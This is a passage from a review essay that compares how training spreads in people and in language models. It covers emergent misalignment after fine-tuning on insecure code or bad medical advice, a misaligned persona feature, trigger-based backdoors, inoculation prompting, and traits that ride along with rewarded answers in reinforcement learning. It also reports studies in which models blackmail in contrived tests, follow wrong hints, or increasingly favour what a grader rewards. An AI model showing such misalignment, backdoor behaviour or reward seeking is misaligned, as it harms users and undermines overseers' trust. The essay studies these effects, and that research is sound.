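People benefited from the start, finding their first combination in 4.99 attempts instead of 8.97. No model found its first combination significantly faster. Gemini's gain came at the second combination, which took it 1.13 attempts instead of 3.30. It evidently had to succeed once in the new room before it could apply what it had learned in the old one.

Xiang and colleagues go too far in concluding that people and models differ in kind, partly because Gemini had little room to improve. Without any help, it found its first combination in 4.75 attempts, slightly fewer than people needed with experience. The people had also explored an earlier room themselves, which may have made them better at searching, whereas the models only read a list of its solutions. Reading the list did not change the models' weights, so it was not training. All four developers have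 since released newer models, which may do better.

### Programming skill from one-word answers

In *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026) took two copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and gave one of them, the teacher, extra training in programming. They then collected its one-word answers to 5,664 questions unrelated to programming. For example, when asked how a lobster and a heart might appear in the same short story, with "jacket" and "tie" as the options, the teacher chose "jacket". They trained the other copy, the student, only on these questions and the teacher's answers.

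The student then solved 51.2% of the problems on a programming test, up from 43.3% and the same as the teacher. A control student trained on the same questions, with the answers shuffled among them, solved 45.9%. The correct pairing of questions and answers therefore added 5.3 points, with a confidence interval from 1.2 to 9.6. Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with five new teachers and found an average benefit of 4.8 points. They also found positive averages in three other models, but those intervals include zero.

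The programming training changed weights that the teacher also uses to choose ordinary words. Zhang and colleagues picked questions on which the original model was almost evenly split, so that a slight change in the weights could change the answer. Each answer therefore reveals a little about how the teacher's weights moved. The student starts with the same weights as the teacher did, and training on thousands of these answers moves them partly in the same direction.

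In ordinary transfer, a learner practises one task and gets better at another. Here, the control student shows that practice at choosing words did little by itself. The extra improvement came from the teacher's earlier programming lessons. Memorising a programmer's taste in clothes should not improve a person's programming in the same way, because two people don't start with identical brains.

Zhang and colleagues also tried the method with a teacher that had memorised the test's solutions and another that had learned a secret code, but the student learned nothing from either. They think the student can pick up only abilities it is already close to having.

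A teacher model can also pass on skills through more ordinary feedback. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), student models improved at mathematics after a teacher model guided their answers to programming or science questions. So when one model learns from another, a gain in a subject the student didn't practise may come from the teacher's earlier training.

### Broad ability from varied training

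The leading models can write programs, summarise contracts and explain a diagnosis. This breadth need not come from far transfer, because their developers train them on material of all these kinds. Hassid, Adi and Schwartz (2026) point out in *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* that training after pretraining now includes hundreds of billions of tokens and thousands of practice environments. When a difficult new test appears, developers collect or generate similar tasks for training, and models often master the test within about a year.

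To see how far such practice can go by itself, Hassid and colleagues trained models from random weights on worked solutions alone, about 3.2 million of them for mathematics. A model with 7 billion weights scored 43% on a hard mathematics competition, and one with 14 billion scored 51% on a programming test. Pretrained versions scored 8 to 20 points higher, so training on broad text also helped.

The training data excluded problems that closely matched the tests, so the models had learned to solve new problems of a familiar kind, which is near transfer. When a model has trained on thousands of kinds of tasks, a task that looks far from most of its training may still be close to some of it.

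This doesn't rule out far transfer in the leading models. Varied practice might teach general methods as well as many specific ones, and Hassid and colleagues tested only fairly small models, and only on mathematics and programming. A direct test would be to train two models on the same varied material, except with one whole subject left out for the second, and compare how well they do in that subject.

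## Why might narrow training spread further in a model than in a person?

Part of the gap between people and models comes from how researchers measure it. GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers before it was trained on insecure code. Afterwards, it gave them 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on questions that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance. Character education raises pupils' scores by an average of 0.24 standard deviations. The model results are shares of extreme answers, while the school result is a shift in an average, so they are not directly comparable.

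### Different measures

We can roughly convert misalignment rates into shifts in standard deviations if we assume that the harmfulness of a model's answers follows a bell-shaped curve, that a judge counts only the most harmful end as misaligned, and that training moves the whole curve. The table shows these shifts for two starting rates.

| Rate before training | Rate after a shift of 0.24 | Shift needed to reach 6% | Shift needed to reach 20% |
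|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.8% | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.5 | 2.2 |

An effect the size of the average character programme's would hardly show up on the tests used for models. The change in GPT-4o is about three to nine times as large, which is a real difference. But both effects are measured in standard deviations, which describe the spread among one model's answers for GPT-4o and the spread among pupils in the school studies. The results for models also include some of the most surprising ones, whereas most of the downloadable models that Schreiber and Goldstein trained on insecure code did not reliably become more misaligned.

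Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, come closer to a fair comparison. They used instructions, examples or training to push three models towards each of 24 traits in turn, such as honesty, spitefulness and power-seeking, and then measured all 24 on a standardised scale. When the target trait shifted as intended, the other traits typically shifted about a quarter as much.

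In the reviews of social and emotional learning, the effect on behaviour or relationships was 42% of the effect on skills in one review and 82% in the other. By this measure, lessons spread further in pupils than training does in models, which is hard to believe. The comparison favours the lessons because the reviews covered outcomes that the programmes were meant to improve, whereas Hunter and colleagues measured every other trait, related or not. But they ignored the direction of each change, so their measure counts chance movements as spread.

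If the true ratio is about a quarter in both cases, much of the gap could come from how strongly the training changes the behaviour it targets. GPT-4o went from rarely writing insecure code to writing it more than 80% of the time. On the conversion above, going from 1% to 80% is a shift of about 3.2 standard deviations. A quarter of that is 0.8, enough to go from 1% to 6%. The close match is partly luck, since the starting rates are guesses. At the same ratio, a lesson that raises honesty by only 0.2 standard deviations would raise some other trait by 0.05 standard deviations, and a trial would need about 6,300 pupils per group to detect that reliably.

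Researchers could find out how much of the gap between models and people is real by using the same kinds of test for both. They could grade models' answers on a scale and compare them with those of an active control, and they could count how many pupils out of several thousand do something seriously dishonest.

### General rules and narrow ones

Training a model to give bad medical advice also changes how it answers on other subjects, and a difference in measurement can't explain why this happens at all. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, argue that answering badly in general is easier to learn than answering badly only about medicine.

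At each layer, a model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers. A direction is a fixed pattern of raising some of those numbers and lowering others. Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned models on different harmful datasets and found that the models converged on the same direction. Strengthening or weakening that direction changes how misaligned a model's answers are.

They then tried to produce a model that gave bad advice about medicine and nothing else. Ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 bad medical answers gave a model that answered medical questions badly about 60% of the time, but it also gave misaligned answers to general questions about 40% of the time. To prevent this, they added a penalty for changing the model's behaviour on other subjects:

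total loss = misfit to the bad medical answers + λ × change on other subjects

The number λ sets the weight of the penalty. The change is measured by the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that the original and fine-tuned models give to each possible next word, and is zero when they agree. With a heavy enough penalty, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. With a lighter penalty, the model could look harmless outside medicine, but scaling up the changes made by fine-tuning revealed a general tendency toward misalignment that had been too weak to notice.

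A narrow solution exists, but ordinary training does not reach it. The general solution fitted the medical training data better with a smaller change to the model, and random changes to the weights damaged it less. The most convincing result was that a narrowly misaligned model became generally misaligned when the researchers continued training it without the penalty that had kept it narrow.

Zhang and colleagues, who trained models on answers from a chemistry forum, looked for a narrow solution in another way. They trained one model on risky financial advice using several learning schedules, which control how much the model is adjusted at each stage of training. No schedule made the model behave noticeably better elsewhere while still fitting the data as well.

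It seems odd that a general rule should fit medical data better than a medical rule does. One possible reason is that a narrow rule has to decide whether each question counts as medical, and training punishes confident mistakes heavily. Suppose that the general model always gives the bad answer a probability of 0.90. The loss on an answer is minus the logarithm of its probability, so its average loss is 0.105. The narrow model gives the bad answer a probability of 0.95 in 98 cases out of 100. In the other two it takes the question for something else (a pain in the jaw could be a dental matter) and gives the bad answer only 0.01. Then

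average loss = 0.98 × 0.051 + 0.02 × 4.605 ≈ 0.142

The narrow model does better on 98% of the questions and still has the higher loss.

This explanation is incomplete, because language models recognise medical questions very well. A model that was unsure whether jaw pain counts as medical could give bad advice on anything remotely medical. That would avoid nearly all of these mistakes without changing its answers about world domination. Researchers could test the explanation by checking whether the general model's advantage is largest on the questions that look least medical.

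The penalty also makes the comparison a little unfair, since a model trained to meet two demands usually meets each less well than a model trained to meet one. The model returned to general misalignment after the penalty was removed, which partly answers this objection.

### The misaligned persona feature

All of this assumes that the model already has a single direction for many kinds of bad conduct. OpenAI's research suggests that this direction comes from pretraining. The researchers fitted a sparse autoencoder to the pretrained model underlying GPT-4o. This tool splits a model's internal activity into patterns called features, many of which respond to a recognisable kind of text. The researchers then looked for features that became more active after fine-tuning on wrong answers.

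The feature that stood out responded most strongly, in ordinary text, to quotations from morally questionable characters, such as a Nazi war criminal and a villain in a story. When the researchers added this feature to the activity of the original GPT-4o, the model gave misaligned answers. Subtracting it from misaligned models made them behave better. The subtraction worked almost completely on the model trained on insecure code, but much less well on one trained on bad legal advice.

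These interventions show that the feature helps cause the behaviour. No one has shown as much about the sources of dishonesty in people. But the interventions are crude, and some answers were incoherent at the strengths needed to cause misalignment. The result for legal advice also suggests that other features matter.

Different kinds of cheating correlate only weakly in children, as do scores on different alignment tests in OpenAI's models. Weak correlations are therefore compatible with a shared cause that only unusual training activates.

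### Bad answers as evidence of a bad author

Pretraining may explain why a model connects insecure code with war criminals. During pretraining, the model has to predict text by millions of authors, and it predicts better if it uses the text so far to infer what the author is like. For example, someone who has just told a cruel joke is more likely than most people to tell another. Fine-tuning on insecure code may then work partly by giving the model evidence about what sort of author the assistant is.

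Suppose that the odds of a malicious author start at 1 to 99, and that each piece of insecure code is three times as likely to come from a malicious author as from a decent one. After five examples,

odds = 1 × 3⁵ to 99 = 243 to 99

probability = 243 ÷ (243 + 99) ≈ 71%

If the user has asked for insecure code for a computer security class, a decent author would write it too. Each example then gives almost no evidence of malice, so the probability that the author is malicious stays near 1%. This fits Betley and colleagues' finding that the classroom request greatly reduced misalignment.

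The calculation leaves out careless authors. If the starting odds are 1 malicious author to 9 careless ones and 90 competent and decent ones, and careless authors write insecure code as often as malicious ones, then after five examples the probability of malice is only about 10%, and that of carelessness is about 87%. Bad answers therefore point to malice only if they look deliberate. This may explain OpenAI's finding that subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones, since a subtle error that nobody mentions looks more deliberate.

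The simple version also predicts too strong an effect. If each example favored malice by three to one, twenty examples would make malice practically certain, yet GPT-4o still gave acceptable answers to most questions after training on 6,000. Fine-tuning evidently does not follow this arithmetic exactly, though a malicious author could also behave normally most of the time.

Thorndike and Woodworth hoped to use correlations between people to predict the effects of training, but this doesn't work well for people. Even if rude people steal more often than polite ones, teaching a child to be rude won't necessarily make them steal. A model, however, has learned from text that rudeness and theft go together. If training on rude answers shifts the model's representation of the author, theft may become more likely too.

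Hunter and colleagues tested this idea. They matched each trait with its nearest equivalent in personality research and asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 for the known correlations between these traits in people. They used these correlations to forecast how fine-tuning a model on one trait would change the others. The table compares this forecast with others by rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect ordering of the changes.

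| Basis of the forecast | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning in other models | 0.71 |
| Average effect of fine-tuning on other traits | 0.58 |
| Effect of simply instructing the model to show the trait | 0.58 |
| Claude's best forecasts | about 0.35 |
| Correlations between traits in people | 0.32 |
| The model's own forecast | 0.24 |

The human correlations clearly contain some information. Hunter and colleagues say they capture roughly half of the predictable signal, because the models' own results correlate with each other at only about 0.69. That estimate is generous, since squaring the two correlations, the usual way to compare how much they explain, gives about a fifth.

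A simpler forecast also did much better, reaching 0.58. It assumed that fine-tuning changes a given trait by about the same amount whatever the training is meant to teach. Some of the errors in the human forecast are also serious. Fine-tuning on cooperation made models more willing to carry out harmful requests and less caring towards the user, the opposite of what human psychology predicts.

However, nobody has a clearly better theory. *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover. (imperfectly but significantly better than chance)* (megasilverfist, 2026) describes how the team invited outsiders to forecast part of the data before publishing it. The forecast based on human psychology scored 0.30 out of a possible 0.85 or so. One outside entry scored 0.36, but only with its many blank cells excluded.

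### Persona selection and its critics

In 2026 Sam Marks, Jack Lindsey and Christopher Olah of Anthropic developed the idea about authors into the persona selection model. According to Hunter and colleagues' summary, pretraining teaches a model a wide range of characters, and later training makes some more probable and others less, until the model mostly behaves like one kind of assistant. Marks and colleagues leave open how much of a model's behaviour this explains. They also suggest adding examples of good AI characters to the training data. This fits Anthropic's finding that training on documents about its constitution, combined with stories about well-behaved AIs, reduced blackmail by its models.

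Hunter and colleagues call the account "directionally correct" but far from complete. Their main objection is that the training method matters. When they trained models towards the same traits by imitation and by reinforcement learning, the two sets of side effects correlated at only 0.42. If training merely selected a character, the method should make less difference. The objection is reasonable but not decisive, because the two methods might select different characters who share the trait. Reinforcement learning rewards the highest score on the trait, so it may favour a character who shows it in an exaggerated form.

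Hunter and colleagues also found that the traits fall into the same three clusters in all three models, and that these clusters together account for about half of the variation. The first combines narcissism, power-seeking and flattery, the second has caring at one end and punitiveness at the other, and the third combines honesty, cooperation and rule-based ethics. A model can therefore become less caring without becoming equally dishonest, which doesn't fit the idea that a model simply has either a good character or an evil one.

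Zhang and colleagues suggest that explanations based on personas may describe a correlation without identifying a mechanism, since a "toxic personality" could just be a name for higher probabilities on certain harmful words. OpenAI's interventions are evidence against the strong version of this objection, because changing one feature changed answers on many subjects.

Some behaviour also spreads without any visible clue about who wrote the training text. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) examines why removing bad examples from fine-tuning data often fails to remove the behaviour. Persona selection is one of the seven hypotheses it discusses, but Engels and Nanda traced two problems in a version of Google's Gemini, confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived test, largely to the teacher model that wrote the training answers. For some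 small sets of prompts, having a different model write the answers removed the problem, while deleting the prompts did not.

Askin and colleagues separated the teacher's effect from the text's more thoroughly. In one experiment, the student model wrote all the text itself, in response to harmless prompts, and a misaligned teacher model only scored each word. The student still became misaligned, more so than when it imitated the teacher's own answers. The choice of text affected how misaligned the student became, but the teacher determined which tasks and subjects showed the strongest misalignment.

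In these experiments the student started with the same weights as the teacher had before its bad training. The same process probably explains how one-word answers about lobsters and jackets passed on programming skill, and it has no counterpart in people. It doesn't explain every case, because bad answers written by people on a chemistry forum also caused misalignment. A good experiment to isolate the inference about authors would keep the insecure code the same and change only how the training text describes its author, for example as a saboteur, a tired beginner or a teacher preparing a class.

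### How much else is in the training?

A child who gets 30 hours of honesty lessons in a year spends about 0.5% of roughly 5,800 waking hours on them. During the rest, the child practices many other things and probably tells some lies. By contrast, the usual fine-tuning experiment trains a model only on bad examples.

Mixing in ordinary data reduces the spread, but less than one might expect. When Soligo and colleagues combined bad medical advice with good advice on other subjects, the model still became broadly misaligned even when only a sixth of the examples were bad. They needed twelve good examples for every bad one to eliminate misaligned answers to general questions, and at that ratio the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time. The good examples had mostly stopped the model from learning the bad advice at all, rather than teaching it to confine that advice to medicine.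 In another team's research, which mixed good and bad answers on the same subject, misalignment spread when a quarter of the answers were bad.

All of these proportions are far higher than the 0.5% of a child's time spent on honesty lessons, so dose could explain much of the difference in how far training spreads. The proportion in Jagadeesh and colleagues' experiment was smaller, at 5%, but still ten times that of the lessons. Replacing that much of a model's ordinary training with conversations about health improved its conduct on other subjects by an average of 11 percentage points.

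As a share of lifetime experience, however, the model's dose is far smaller than the child's. If 6,000 examples contain 2 million words and the model had already trained on 10 trillion, fine-tuning makes up 0.00002% of the total. Thirty hours is about 0.06% of a ten-year-old's waking life. Hunter and colleagues used only 50 examples for each trait. If dose is the explanation, recent and undiluted practice must count for much more in a model than everything that came before.

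An experiment could mix a fixed set of 6,000 bad examples with varying amounts of ordinary conversation, from none to 199 examples for each bad one, which would match the share of the school lessons. If the model still learned the bad behaviour but it no longer spread to other tasks, dilution could explain why training stays narrow in people. If both disappeared together, as in the medical experiment, dilution would explain only why short courses teach so little.

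### Knowing that a lesson is a lesson

Pupils know when they are in a lesson. When a teacher asks what an honest person would do, a pupil can give the right answer without committing to being honest in the playground. A model's fine-tuning examples usually look like ordinary requests rather than exercises.

Researchers can add such a mark. Hunter and colleagues describe a method called inoculation prompting, which two teams introduced in 2025. The researchers keep the bad answers in the training data but rewrite the requests to ask explicitly for bad behaviour. Models trained this way show less misalignment when nobody asks for it. The classroom request for insecure code works similarly, though it also gives an innocent reason.

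The proposed explanation is that requesting the bad answer makes it more probable, so training has less to correct. Training pushes on a word's score with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that word. If p is 0.02 for a word of insecure code, the push is 0.98. If the prompt requests insecure code and p is already 0.90, the push is 0.10. The model can then fit the training data with little change to how it behaves without the request.

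If something similar happens in people, asking for good behaviour may be a poor way to make it habitual. Lepper's experiment with the forbidden toy fits this, since the children who had obeyed the milder threat later cheated less.

Models also learn when a lesson applies if the training data gives them a cue. When Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code only after a trigger, it gave misaligned answers only when the trigger was present. An innocent request during training can also leave misalignment that returns when a later prompt resembles that request. People and models may therefore differ more in how much context their training supplies than in how they use it. For example, a school lesson comes with a room, a timetable and a teacher, none of which are present in a shop.

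Context also doesn't explain every failure of transfer. The children in the Kolkata markets had good reason to do well on the written subtraction problems, and reminding them of their usual methods barely helped.

A trial in schools could test the explanation. Half the classes would have lessons labelled as honesty lessons. The others would face the same situations in ordinary games and group work, without being told that these were about honesty. Later, a different adult would give all the children a chance to cheat.

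### Traits that accompany success

Most of the experiments on misalignment train models to imitate bad answers. In reinforcement learning, a trait can become more common just because it tends to accompany the answers that earn a reward. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that this follows the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology for how selection shifts a population's average. For a trait that anyone can read off the answer itself,

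change in the average trait = covariance of ω and s

Here s measures how strongly an answer shows the trait, and ω is the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before.

Suppose that 40% of a model's answers agree with a hint from the user. Three-quarters of these answers are correct, and a quarter of the others are. A training step makes every correct answer 20% more probable and the wrong answers correspondingly less probable. The share of answers that agree with the hint then rises from 40% to about 44%, although the grader checks only whether answers are correct.

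Soubki and colleagues ran an experiment like this with a very small model and multiple-choice arithmetic questions. They rewarded the model only for right answers. When the hints in training were correct at least half the time, the model ended up following almost every wrong hint in a separate test. The equation closely matched the change.

However, following a hint that is usually right does earn rewards, so this is a learned shortcut rather than a trait that spread without being rewarded itself. The equation is also true by definition. It describes how a training step spread a trait, but it can't be used to predict which traits will accompany success. The idea still raises a worry about character lessons, because if teachers praise answers that sound honest, the trait that accompanies praise may be skill at pleasing teachers.

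Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training will favour strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward for its own sake. *Physics of RL*, which describes an earlier toy model, proposes the same hypothesis.

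As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a model trains for 100 rounds, spread evenly over ten environments, and each round multiplies the odds of any strategy that succeeds in that round by 1.2. A trick that works in only one environment gains from ten rounds, which multiplies its odds by about 6. A strategy that works in every environment gains from all 100, which multiplies its odds by about 80 million, so it can become dominant even if it starts out extremely rare.

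The evidence from real models is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in July 2026 that as a model went through reinforcement learning, it increasingly favored what the grader would reward when that conflicted with what other people wanted. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to reproduce this with Olmo 3, an open model, and found no such effect.

On this reasoning, varied training should spread further than narrow training in people too. A possible example is the German mentors, who took children cooking and to the zoo and may have made them more honest. Narrow fine-tuning of models looks like an exception, probably because it strengthens a general tendency that the model already learned from its extremely varied pretraining.

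### Memory, identity and other people

A programmer who spends a week writing insecure code for a dishonest employer still remembers years of being honest. If self-perception theory is right and people infer their own character from their actions, those years count as evidence too. In the earlier calculation, someone with a long record of honesty might start with odds of 99,999 to 1 against being malicious. Five dishonest acts, each three times as likely from a malicious person, would raise the probability of being malicious to only 0.24%. The programmer can also blame the employer, which further weakens the evidence of malice. A colleague or friend may object before the habit spreads.

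A model being fine-tuned has no such record to draw on, and nobody objects between examples. OpenAI also trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, to give wrong answers. Its written reasoning had sometimes mentioned its role as ChatGPT, but after this training it occasionally described a "bad boy persona" instead.

An assistant's good behaviour may also be a fairly thin layer over what the model learned in pretraining. Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned models on answers meant to teach nothing in particular. In one of them, Qwen3.5-9B, traits still moved about half as far as they typically did when the training was meant to teach some other trait. This model's average changes across all the training meant to teach a trait had a correlation of 0.88 with the differences between it and its pretrained version. Fine-tuning of almost any kind seems to have partly undone its training as an assistant.

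Both of those quantities are differences from the same starting scores, which raises the correlation artificially. The correlation was 0.72 after adjusting for this, and only 0.43 for the training that taught nothing in particular. Loss of earlier training can't fully explain emergent misalignment either. In other experiments, models fine-tuned on good answers to the same questions hardly changed, and a model that had never been trained as an assistant also became misaligned after learning to write insecure code.

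Researchers could test the role of memory by adding a record of the assistant's earlier honest conduct to each training example. If the record reduced the spread, a lack of personal history would be part of the explanation. The record might instead increase the spread, since a model could learn to behave badly despite it.

Experts on language models disagree about whether people would respond differently from models to the same training. When Soligo and colleagues' results first appeared, one of the researchers suggested that a child who often watched a parent punch a doctor would learn to hit people in general, and would not stay polite to police officers. A sceptic found it strange that so many kinds of bad conduct were linked, as if training a child to punch doctors also made them kick cats and trample flowers. Another reader replied that such training would have that effect on a child.

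Nobody has evidence from such an experiment, but the reply is plausible. A boxer can hit people for years without attacking doctors, because boxing has rules, a referee and an opponent who has agreed to fight. A child whose parents praised every punch at a doctor would have none of these, and the child's training would be much more like that of a model trained on insecure code.
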